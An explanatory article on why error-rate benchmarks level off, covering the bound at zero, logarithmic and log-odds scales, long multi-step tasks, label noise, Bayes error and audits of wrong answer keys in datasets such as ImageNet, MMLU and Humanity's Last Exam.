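# Why error-rate benchmarks saturate, and how new tasks replace them as measures of AI progress

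## What is an error-rate benchmark, and when is it saturated?

An error-rate benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a recorded answer, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how often they answer wrongly. The items may be photographs to name, recordings to transcribe or exam questions to answer. Researchers have built thousands of these tests, and the scores are much of the evidence people cite in arguments about how fast AI is improving. But an error rate cannot fall below zero, so scores on any successful benchmark eventually level off, whatever the systems can do on other tasks.

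### Labels, errors and guesses

For example, an experimenter might collect 1,000 photographs of animals and have a person record the name of the animal in each one as its label. The system learns from 900 of the labeled photographs, called the training set, and is tested on the other 100, called the test set. During the test, the system receives the pictures without their labels and names the animal in each. A short program then compares these names with the labels. If 92 match and 8 do not, the error rate is 8%, and the accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, is 92%.

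The split matters because a system could get every training photograph right by memorising it. What anyone wants to know is how it does on pictures it has not met. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, write the measured error of a system f as

R̂(f) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of test items, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the scoring rule, here 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The measured error estimates another quantity, the error that the system would make on average over an endless supply of new pictures from the same source. Three conditions together make the estimate a good one: the system has not learned from the test items, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The last condition bites hard in the toy case. Eight mistakes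 in 100 photographs are compatible with a long-run error anywhere from about 4% to about 15%.

The error rate counts every answer that differs from the label as an error, even when the label is wrong. If an annotator labeled a picture of a husky "wolf", a system that answers "husky" is marked wrong.

Scoring rules differ too. In the best-known image recognition contest, systems sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so each picture has only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system can't tell which one the label names. The organisers therefore let each system make five guesses and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched.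 Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong, and top-1 error is the share for which the first guess is wrong. Suppose a system's first guess is right for 80 of the 100 animal photographs, and the label appears among guesses two to five for another 12. Its top-1 error is 20% and its top-5 error is 8%.

The organisers also tried a third rule, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three rules ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error, the simplest.

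### Human baselines

Many benchmark reports give a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items. ImageNet's baseline comes from very few people. Russakovsky and colleagues had one annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, at roughly a minute each, by picking five categories from the list of 1,000. That annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 classification contest. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong, almost half of them through not noticing that the right category was on the list. "Human level" on ImageNet could therefore mean 5% or 12%, depending on how long the person had practised, but 5.1% became the usual figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a neural network with 4.94% error, the first published result to beat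 that figure, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

Reports on more recent benchmarks often describe their human baselines less precisely. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one of the rest stated a time limit for its annotators. The team then had 153 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks under different viewing conditions, and ran 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Few benchmark makers would choose a limit as harsh as 80 milliseconds, and Kang and colleagues recommend the unhurried condition as the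 standard. Still, viewing conditions changed human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on a single benchmark, far more than the margins by which models usually "pass" humans.

### Why researchers share their tests

Benchmarks began as a way to choose computers. Buyers ran the same program on several machines to see which to purchase, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts. Benchmarks became a research method in AI after a collapse of trust, which the linguist Mark Liberman describes in his lecture slides *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015). He starts with John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, who complained in 1969 that people working on speech recognition built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. Pierce wrote that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". From 1975 to 1986 there was no US research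 funding for speech recognition or machine translation.

Charles Wayne, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA, found a way to restart it in 1985. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would score every team on the same data with a published metric, and the teams would have to explain their methods to one another. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But the scoring was automatic and the code was public, and people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset, while all 274 at a comparable conference in 2010 did. Liberman thinks this change of habits probably did more for language technology than better algorithms or the growth of digital text, though that is hard to prove because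 all three happened together.

Benchmarks have practical advantages. Collecting data is difficult and costly, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, so reusing one dataset saves hundreds of groups the work and expense of collecting their own. Scores are comparable because every system is tested on the same items under the same rule. Each system also gets a single number, which a funder can read without understanding how the system works.

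A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by error rate. For ImageNet, the organisers published labelled training pictures and unlabelled test pictures, and ran a server that scored the teams' answers. Plotting the best score so far against the date gives a curve, which is what people usually mean by progress on a benchmark.

Developers who repeatedly adjust a system after seeing its test score slowly fit it to the test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* acknowledges that this reuse appears to remove the statistical guarantee that a fresh test set provides. In image classification, the damage to rankings seems to have been small. The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a test with tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet, although their accuracies do not carry over from one dataset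 to the other. A leaderboard is therefore better evidence of how systems rank than of how well any of them performs.

### What saturation means

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer show which is better. The standard example is MNIST, a test of reading single handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the field regards it as too easy and essentially solved. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to the uncertainty in those scores.

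A model can outscore people on a benchmark before the benchmark is saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the top model in the 2022 Visual Question Answering Challenge reached 84.3% accuracy, against a human baseline of about 80%. Its error rate was still nearly 16%, which left enough room for a better model to score clearly higher. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because those scores are often missing or inconsistent.

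A flat curve also doesn't prove saturation by itself. When the best systems score about the same but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and progress can resume. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, speech recognition systems stalled around 2000 with 20 to 30% of words wrong, but Liberman later showed the error rate falling again. In slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give a newer example, the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Models scored about the same on it until a change in how developers built them separated their scores. The index behind the count of 29 measures only how close the top scores are, so some of those benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

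While a benchmark's score curve is flat, it is hard to tell why. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) lists three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or the scores have reached the ceiling. Loss of interest is not unusual. Of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks in the paper's data, about half had results from fewer than three points in time. Among the 1,079 score histories long enough to show a trend, 378 rose early and then levelled off. Another 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped, so before the jump they could easily have been mistaken for benchmarks on which progress had ended.

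A benchmark can be saturated before the task it tests is solved. A score describes performance on one dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a claim about image recognition in general needs further evidence that the result extends to other collections of images and that the test captures what people mean by the task. The digits in MNIST, for example, are small, grey and neatly cropped. The researchers who built a later dataset of house numbers, cut from street photographs, described reading digits in natural scenes as a significantly harder problem that was still unsolved. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI made a similar point in spring 2023 about ChatGPT, which did quite well on some benchmarks but still gave its users wrong answers. Sometimes, though, systems that saturate a test have mastered the task, so Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in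 itself and as a problem only where that mastery is missing.

Liberman summarized thirty years of shared tests by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. An error rate can't go below zero, so each gain leaves less room for the next. Wrong labels can keep the measured rate above zero, because even a perfect system loses points when it disagrees with a mistaken answer key. A test with too few items also can't separate systems whose true error rates are close, because luck on a handful of items decides their order.

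These are limits of the tests, and systems keep improving on other tasks after their scores on one benchmark level off. ImageNet's best accuracy, about 91% in 2021, rose by only 0.1 of a percentage point in 2022, and Stanford HAI reported minimal progress that year on most of the 50 or so benchmarks it had examined. According to Ott and colleagues, however, the institute's 2021 review had already found that language systems were outpacing the available tests, even as gains on vision benchmarks flattened. Researchers kept writing new tests, and a large share of those quickly approached saturation.

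## Why does an error rate flatten as it nears zero?

Suppose an image classifier gets 28% of its test pictures wrong, and its developers halve that error every two years. Over eight years, the error falls to 14%, then 7%, 3.5% and 1.75%. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but accuracy rises by 14 percentage points in the first two years, then by 7, 3.5 and 1.75 points. On a chart of accuracy against time, this steady improvement looks like rapid progress followed by a plateau.

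The plateau comes from the bound at zero. At an error of 1.75%, the classifier has at most 1.75 points left to gain.

The bound also shrinks the differences between developers. If a rival follows the leader's path two years late, its error is 28% when the leader's is 14%, a gap of 14 points. Six years later the gap is 1.75 points, although the rival is still two years behind and makes twice as many mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If a score has an upper limit and never falls when a developer uses more computing power, two developers whose effective computing power grows exponentially will end up with practically the same score, even if one's grows faster. So when cheap models seem to catch up with expensive ones on a benchmark, the cause may be the upper limit on the benchmark's scores.

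### The logarithm of the error

An error that halves at regular intervals follows the formula

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−kt)

where E₀ is the starting error, t is the time in years and k sets the speed of the decline. For a halving every two years, k is about 0.35. The error falls by k × E per year, so the fall slows as the error shrinks, from about 9.7 points a year at 28% to 0.6 points a year at 1.75%. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

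−log E(t) = −log E₀ + kt

which is a straight line with slope k. This scale has no upper end, because −log E grows without limit as E approaches zero. In base 10 it gives the number of "nines" of reliability: 1 at 90% accuracy, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

Fogelson and colleagues give a reason why a real error rate might fall this way. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of the compute used to train it. If the loss per token is L and an answer needs T tokens, all of them right, the chance of a correct answer is about e^(−LT). When that chance is high, the error rate is close to L × T, so it shrinks in proportion to the loss. On a standard estimate of the power, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A developer who used ten times as much compute every year would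 therefore halve the error rate roughly every two years, as in the example above. The derivation treats tokens as independent and leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove, so real curves may well bend. A straight line on this scale can also hide how fast compute grows, since each halving takes about 90 times as much as the one before.

In a survey of what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had done for AI, the writer Sarah Constantin wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing because yearly gains in accuracy were shrinking. Others pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. She withdrew the claim after replotting results on six image datasets as −log(error) in 2017. With one possible exception, they all kept rising, some in clear straight lines. ImageNet's results from 2010 to 2016 also rose roughly in a line, apart from a jump in 2012.

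Her exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best methods of 1998 misread 0.7 to 0.8% of them. *Classification datasets results*, a crowdsourced table of published scores, lists later records of 0.4% in 2003, 0.39% in 2006, 0.23% in 2012 and 0.21% in 2013, with nothing lower in 2014 or 2015. The error roughly halved in the five years to 2003, then took ten years to nearly halve again. So MNIST's curve flattened even on the log scale, where the bound at zero can't be the reason. By then the best method misread only about twenty digits in every 10,000. A few wrong labels would be enough to flatten the curve at that level, but so would a few illegible digits, or researchers moving on to harder tests, and we can't tell from the plot which it was.

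### Log-odds

The negative logarithm of the error, −log E, works badly when the error is near 100%. If models go from 1% to 10% accuracy on a very hard exam, they answer ten times as many questions correctly, but their error falls only from 99% to 90%, and −log E barely changes.

Log-odds stretch both ends of the accuracy scale. They are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, or log((1 − E)/E), where E is the error rate. At 90% accuracy a system gives 9 right answers for each wrong one, and at 99% it gives 99, so the log-odds (in natural logarithms) rise from 2.2 to 4.6. Going from 50% to 90% raises them slightly less, from 0 to 2.2. Going from 1% to 10% raises them exactly as much as going from 90% to 99%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which presents a way to predict a model's scores on tests it hasn't taken, includes log-odds among its scales because models bunch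 near the floor on hard benchmarks and near the ceiling on easy ones.

On the two scales, the classifier from the start of this section looks like this:

| Year | Error | Points gained | −ln(error) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 14% | 14 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 7% | 7 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 1.75% | 1.75 | 4.05 | 4.03 |

Each time the error rate E halves, its negative logarithm rises by 0.69. The log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.87, then 0.77, 0.73 and 0.71, so on that scale the classifier's improvement slowed slightly. The two scales nearly coincide at low error rates, because almost every answer is right and the odds are close to 1/E.

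Behind each scale is an assumption about what steady progress means. On the −log scale, progress is steady if the same share of the remaining errors disappears each year. The log-odds fit a different picture, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

score = σ(α(C − D))

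where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score responds and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With only one benchmark, and with D and α fixed at 0 and 1, the capability is simply the log-odds of the score.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) derives a similar curve from the individual pictures. Each picture has a difficulty and each model a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. Difficulty follows a bell curve, so most pictures are of middling difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. As a model's skill rises, it first gets the large middle group right, and then only the few hard pictures are left. If skill rises in equal steps of a suitable size, accuracy goes from 50% to 84%, then 97.7%, then 99.9%.

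This version replaces the S-shaped curve behind log-odds with a slightly different one based on the bell curve, and the scale that straightens this curve is called the probit. The difference matters near the ceiling. As skill rises in equal steps, the error rate falls from 50% to 16%, 2.3% and then 0.13%. Each step removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before, so steady growth in skill would look like acceleration on a −log plot. The paper warns against taking its model as the true explanation.

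### Which scale is right?

The data do little to rule out any of three scales for measuring accuracy, because a straight line fits well on all of them. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared models' accuracies on two image tests with their accuracies on newer versions of the same tests. On CIFAR-10, which uses small pictures, a straight line explained 98.1% of the variation in raw accuracy, 99.6% on the probit scale and 99.8% in log-odds. For ImageNet, the figures were 98.4%, 99.5% and 99.6%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that a straight line fit better on the transformed scales than on raw accuracy, most visibly when the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

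But *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fit the ImageNet results almost identically well with two straight segments joined at a corner, and suggests that the probit's success may be a coincidence. Ho and colleagues found something similar in 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation, and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8%. The image results also don't show that equal distances on the probit scale are equal amounts of progress, because a scale can make the relationship between two tests perfectly linear without having that property.

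The choice of scale can still change a conclusion. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference between models on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds the ratio was 0.98, so the new exam seemed to spread the models out no further than the old one. Six models are too few to detect anything but a large departure from 1. Costa argues more generally that log-odds and probits suit a score bounded at both ends, but that these bounds don't make either scale uniquely correct.

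Log-odds don't straighten every curve either. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 record-breaking improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021 and converted the scores to log-odds. Successive improvements still tended to shrink, and on their fitted curve the tenth is typically about a quarter the size of the first. Gains that shrink this slowly would still add up without limit, so they concluded that the benchmarks of the time were generally far from any error floor. However, no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and they could not rule out a faster decay, which would make the error level off above zero.

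The value of an improvement depends on how the system is used. If a system sorts a million photographs a day, cutting its error rate from 2% to 1% saves 10,000 corrections a day, and so does cutting it from 50% to 49%. If every correction takes the same effort, the raw error rate is the right scale, and the gains really do shrink near zero because few errors remain. But someone who runs the system until it makes a mistake cares about how many photographs it sorts per mistake, which averages 1/E for an error rate of E. Going from 2% to 1% doubles that average from 50 to 100, while going from 50% to 49% leaves it at about two.

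Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. Her success rate can't pass 100%, so better models eventually make little difference to her. Her colleague wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, so he keeps benefiting as models improve.

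The scale also affects how sudden an advance looks. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 jump in Constantin's plot, mislabelled 16.4% of ImageNet's pictures, while every entry in the two previous contests had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years ahead of the earlier trend that was. It uses the method in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which calculates how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress and subtracts the years that actually passed. AlexNet was 3 years ahead when measured by raw error, 4 by the logarithm of the error and 6 by 1/E.

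AI Impacts thought the logarithm and 1/E more plausible than raw error, since cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three results fall short of the ten years that the group requires to call a jump a substantial discontinuity, so the conclusion is the same on each scale, even though changing the scale doubles the size of the jump. The test is rough, because two years of earlier contests provide almost no evidence about the shape of the trend.

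### Small errors in long tasks

Small differences in accuracy near 100% matter most when a task has many steps. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, gives the example of a 100-step task. At 99% accuracy per step, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. A benchmark that tests single steps would show this improvement as a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The improvement also reduces how much supervision the work needs. Someone who wants each unsupervised stretch to succeed nine times in ten has to check after every 10 steps at 99% accuracy, but only after about every 105 steps at 99.9%.

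Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example had to get a series of pictures right. At a 28% error rate, it would have an even chance of getting through about 2 pictures. With each halving of the error rate, that number would rise to about 5, 10, 19 and then 39. Over those eight years, its accuracy levels off while the length of series it can manage roughly doubles every two years.

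Sinha and colleagues also tested real models by giving each one a list of words paired with numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so they would have scored about the same on a one-turn benchmark. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer, though even the best in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error.

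That is far worse than the formula predicts from near-perfect accuracy on the first turn, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the team planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this weakness. GPT-5, the best of them at the time, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up.

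On more realistic work, the formula fails in the other direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents doing research-engineering tasks fail at a constant rate for every minute the task would take a person. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

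## How do wrong or ambiguous labels stop the error above zero?

If 50 of 1,000 animal photographs are labelled with the wrong animal, a system that identifies every animal correctly is still marked wrong on those 50, so its measured error is 5%. This 5% is the test's label-noise floor, equivalent to a noise ceiling of 95% accuracy.

### The arithmetic of the floor

Let η be the share of items with a wrong label, and r the system's true error, the share of items it really gets wrong. On correctly labelled items, the system loses a mark whenever it makes a mistake, so these items add (1 − η) × r to the measured error. On mislabelled items, the right answer loses the mark, and the only answer that earns one is a mistake that happens to match the wrong label. If a wrong answer does this with probability q, these items add η × (1 − rq). The sum is

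E = η + r(1 − η − ηq)

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and there are so many possible answers that q is practically zero. A system with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 14.5%. If its developers cut the true error by 90%, to 1%, the measured error falls by only about 60%, to 5.95%.

With only two possible answers, a wrong answer to a mislabeled question always matches the label, so q is 1 and the two measured errors are 14% and 5.9%. The floor is 5% for any q, because q affects the measured error only when the system makes mistakes.

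Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same relation for labels that change at random, with every other class equally likely. They tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits after changing 36% of the labels. As a neural network learned, its measured accuracy tracked its true accuracy almost exactly as the relation predicts, and the relation gives a network that reads every digit correctly a score of 64%. Random noise of this kind narrows the measured gaps between systems but keeps them in the right order.

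Real labelling mistakes are less random. A blurred photograph can fool both the annotator and the system, and a system that learns from an annotator's labels can pick up the annotator's habits. The formula then fails, and a more general one takes its place:

E = (1 − η) × r₁ + η × (1 − m)

Here r₁ is the error on correctly labelled items, and m is the share of mislabelled items on which the system's answer matches the wrong label. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong because annotators called some huskies wolves. A system that repeats 60% of these mistakes and makes no others has a true error of 3% but a measured error of 2%. A system that makes no mistakes has a measured error of 5%, so it scores worse.

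Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random label noise is the only kind that always leaves the truly best system with the best score, whatever the systems and the data. In one experiment, they changed 42% of the labels non-uniformly, switching labels from each class to one particular other class. They then fitted decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, and chose the tree size that scored best on the noisy labels. Its true accuracy was 18% lower than that of the best size. But for a neural network on the same data, measured and true accuracy peaked at almost the same point, so the best system can still score best when the noise isn't uniform.

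### What can be repaired?

Some faults need only a better key. If the label says "wolf" and the picture shows a husky, someone can change the label.

Other items have several right answers, like the ImageNet picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple. The label is correct but incomplete, so the scoring should accept either answer. ImageNet roughly allowed for this by giving models five guesses per picture, and researchers later relabelled its pictures to allow several answers.

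In word sense disambiguation, a system picks which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three professional lexicographers review 363 items on which language models disputed the existing label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, 29 of them because all three experts chose different senses. The dictionary draws fine distinctions, such as separate senses of "however" for concession and contrast. When the team merged such senses into broader ones, the experts agreed more often and the models scored higher, without anyone relabelling the items. However, the test then no longer measured whether a system can make the fine distinctions.

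The remaining error is Bayes error, which no system can avoid because the input does not determine the answer. If a pen stroke could be a 1 or a 7, neither a better system nor a more careful annotator can tell from the stroke alone which one the writer meant. More input, such as the rest of the postcode, might settle it, but that would be a different test.

### Estimating the Bayes error

On a test with two possible answers, let p be the probability that the first is right, given everything the input shows. The best any system can do is pick the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. If 900 of 1,000 handwritten digits are unmistakable and the other 100 are each 70% likely to be a 1 and 30% likely to be a 7, the Bayes error is 3%.

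*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) turns this definition into an estimate by averaging min(p, 1 − p) over the items in a dataset. The method needs no classifier, and it is right on average if the probabilities are exact. But nobody knows the exact probabilities, so researchers usually ask many people to label each item and use the share of votes instead.

Too few votes per item make the estimate of the lowest possible error too low. With one vote per item, every item looks certain and the estimate is zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) bounded this bias in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. For a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 picture test, with about 50 votes per picture, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. That bound is 200 times tighter than the previous one, but still more than five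 times the 0.05% error rate of a good image classifier on the same task.

The voters may also have a harder task than the people who made the original labels. CIFAR-10's pictures came from internet searches for the name of each class, and the dataset's makers shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The later voters saw only the shrunken versions and were often unsure. The Bayes error estimated from their votes was higher than the 0.05% error the classifier had achieved, so the estimate was almost certainly too high.

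Ushio and colleagues correct for this by keeping the items in order, from least to most likely to belong to the first class, and rescaling the probabilities to fit the original labels. If the order is right, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error with enough data. It also depends on the rescaling method. On a test with pictures of clothing, one alternative method gave a Bayes error well above the error of a network the team had trained. Even probabilities that match the overall frequencies perfectly can give a wrong estimate. If half the pictures show cats, giving every picture a 50% chance of showing a cat matches the overall frequency, but it leads to an estimated Bayes error of 50% even when every cat is obvious.

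This kind of estimate can also count fixable labelling mistakes as unavoidable error. Suppose every animal is easy to recognise, but annotators randomly mislabel 5% of the pictures in a two-class dataset. Each picture then has a 95% chance of having the right label, so the formula gives a Bayes error of 5%, even though careful relabelling would remove all of it.

### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. One dataset has 50 million items, too many for people to check, so a program first picked out possible errors. For each dataset, a classifier gave probabilities for items whose labels it had not been trained on. If it gave a picture labelled "cheetah" at least as high a probability of being a tiger as it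 gave, on average, to pictures labelled "tiger", the program counted the picture as a probable tiger. The program used these counts to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many items, starting with those whose label was least probable compared with the best alternative.

Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item, next to clear examples of the two classes in question. They could choose the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted the label as wrong unless at least three of the five chose the original. For the two largest datasets the workers checked only a sample.

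| Dataset | Contents | Flagged | Confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small pictures, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
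| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average is 3.3%. Workers confirmed only about half of the program's flags on average, so counting every flag as an error would have greatly overstated the number of label errors.

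But the program also missed errors. Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending more than a minute on each, and found faults in 16% of those the program had not flagged. That puts the share of faulty labels in ImageNet nearer 20% than 6%. More than half of the missed faults, though, were pictures with two right labels, and only a fifth had a single clear correction. ImageNet's error floor therefore depends heavily on how the scoring treats pictures with two right labels.

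Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet as a whole, but it changed the ranking sharply on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On these pictures, NASNet-large, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet-large gave the old, wrong label for 19.6% of the pictures, compared with 6.5% for ResNet-18. Random mistakes would almost never match a wrong label in a test with 1,000 classes.

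Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the regular patterns in annotators' mistakes, or that developers chose network designs by their scores on the faulty labels. The comparison may favour networks like ResNet-18, because a similar network, ResNet-50, was used to flag the pictures and propose the new labels. The relabelled pictures make up less than 3% of the test, too few to change the overall ranking. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if their share rose to about 9%.

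Newer audits have found faults in many language tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and notes that wrong answer keys limit scores on MMLU's Arabic counterpart to about 96%. An automated review in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 26.6% of the 1,047 reference answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with all seven of the flags they reviewed, but seven are too few to confirm that rate.

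Removing faulty questions can raise scores without reordering the models. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the answer keys for 612 medical questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed on or that every tested model had missed. A second review upheld 125 of the model's objections. Without those 125 questions, all twelve models scored two to three points higher, and the only change in the ranking was that two models were no longer tied.

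Wrong answer keys matter even when scores are far from the ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions with help from language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on text questions where the problem or the answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only exam. Before the revision, a reader could easily have mistaken those ten points for a lack of knowledge.

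Most of these audits share a bias because they look for faults where models disagree with the answer key. As *Jais 3* acknowledges, this search cannot find faults in questions that all the selected models "answered correctly". If a model matches a wrong key, nobody checks the question, and the model keeps the mark. Corrections therefore tend to raise scores. Philippov and colleagues point out that every label they changed moved towards an answer that at least one leading model had preferred.

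Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong answer keys using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. More able models should be right more often on a sound question, so if they match the key less often than weak models do, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel applied this test to 114 models and about 21,000 questions. Other language models then judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys to be wrong, though an error that all strong models share could still be mistaken for a fault in the key. No method is likely to catch every invalid question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared several methods on a set of school mathematics problems that people had already checked, and none found all the invalid ones.

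### Scores beyond the floor

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years. They found that 3.8% of the pages belonged in another category, 1.5% fitted more than one and 5.2% fitted none, so 10.5% had faulty labels. Yet the best published error rate on this test is 1.2%. If the test pages resemble the rest, that system must have reproduced more than two-thirds of the wrong labels, even if all its measured errors fell on pages labelled with the wrong category.

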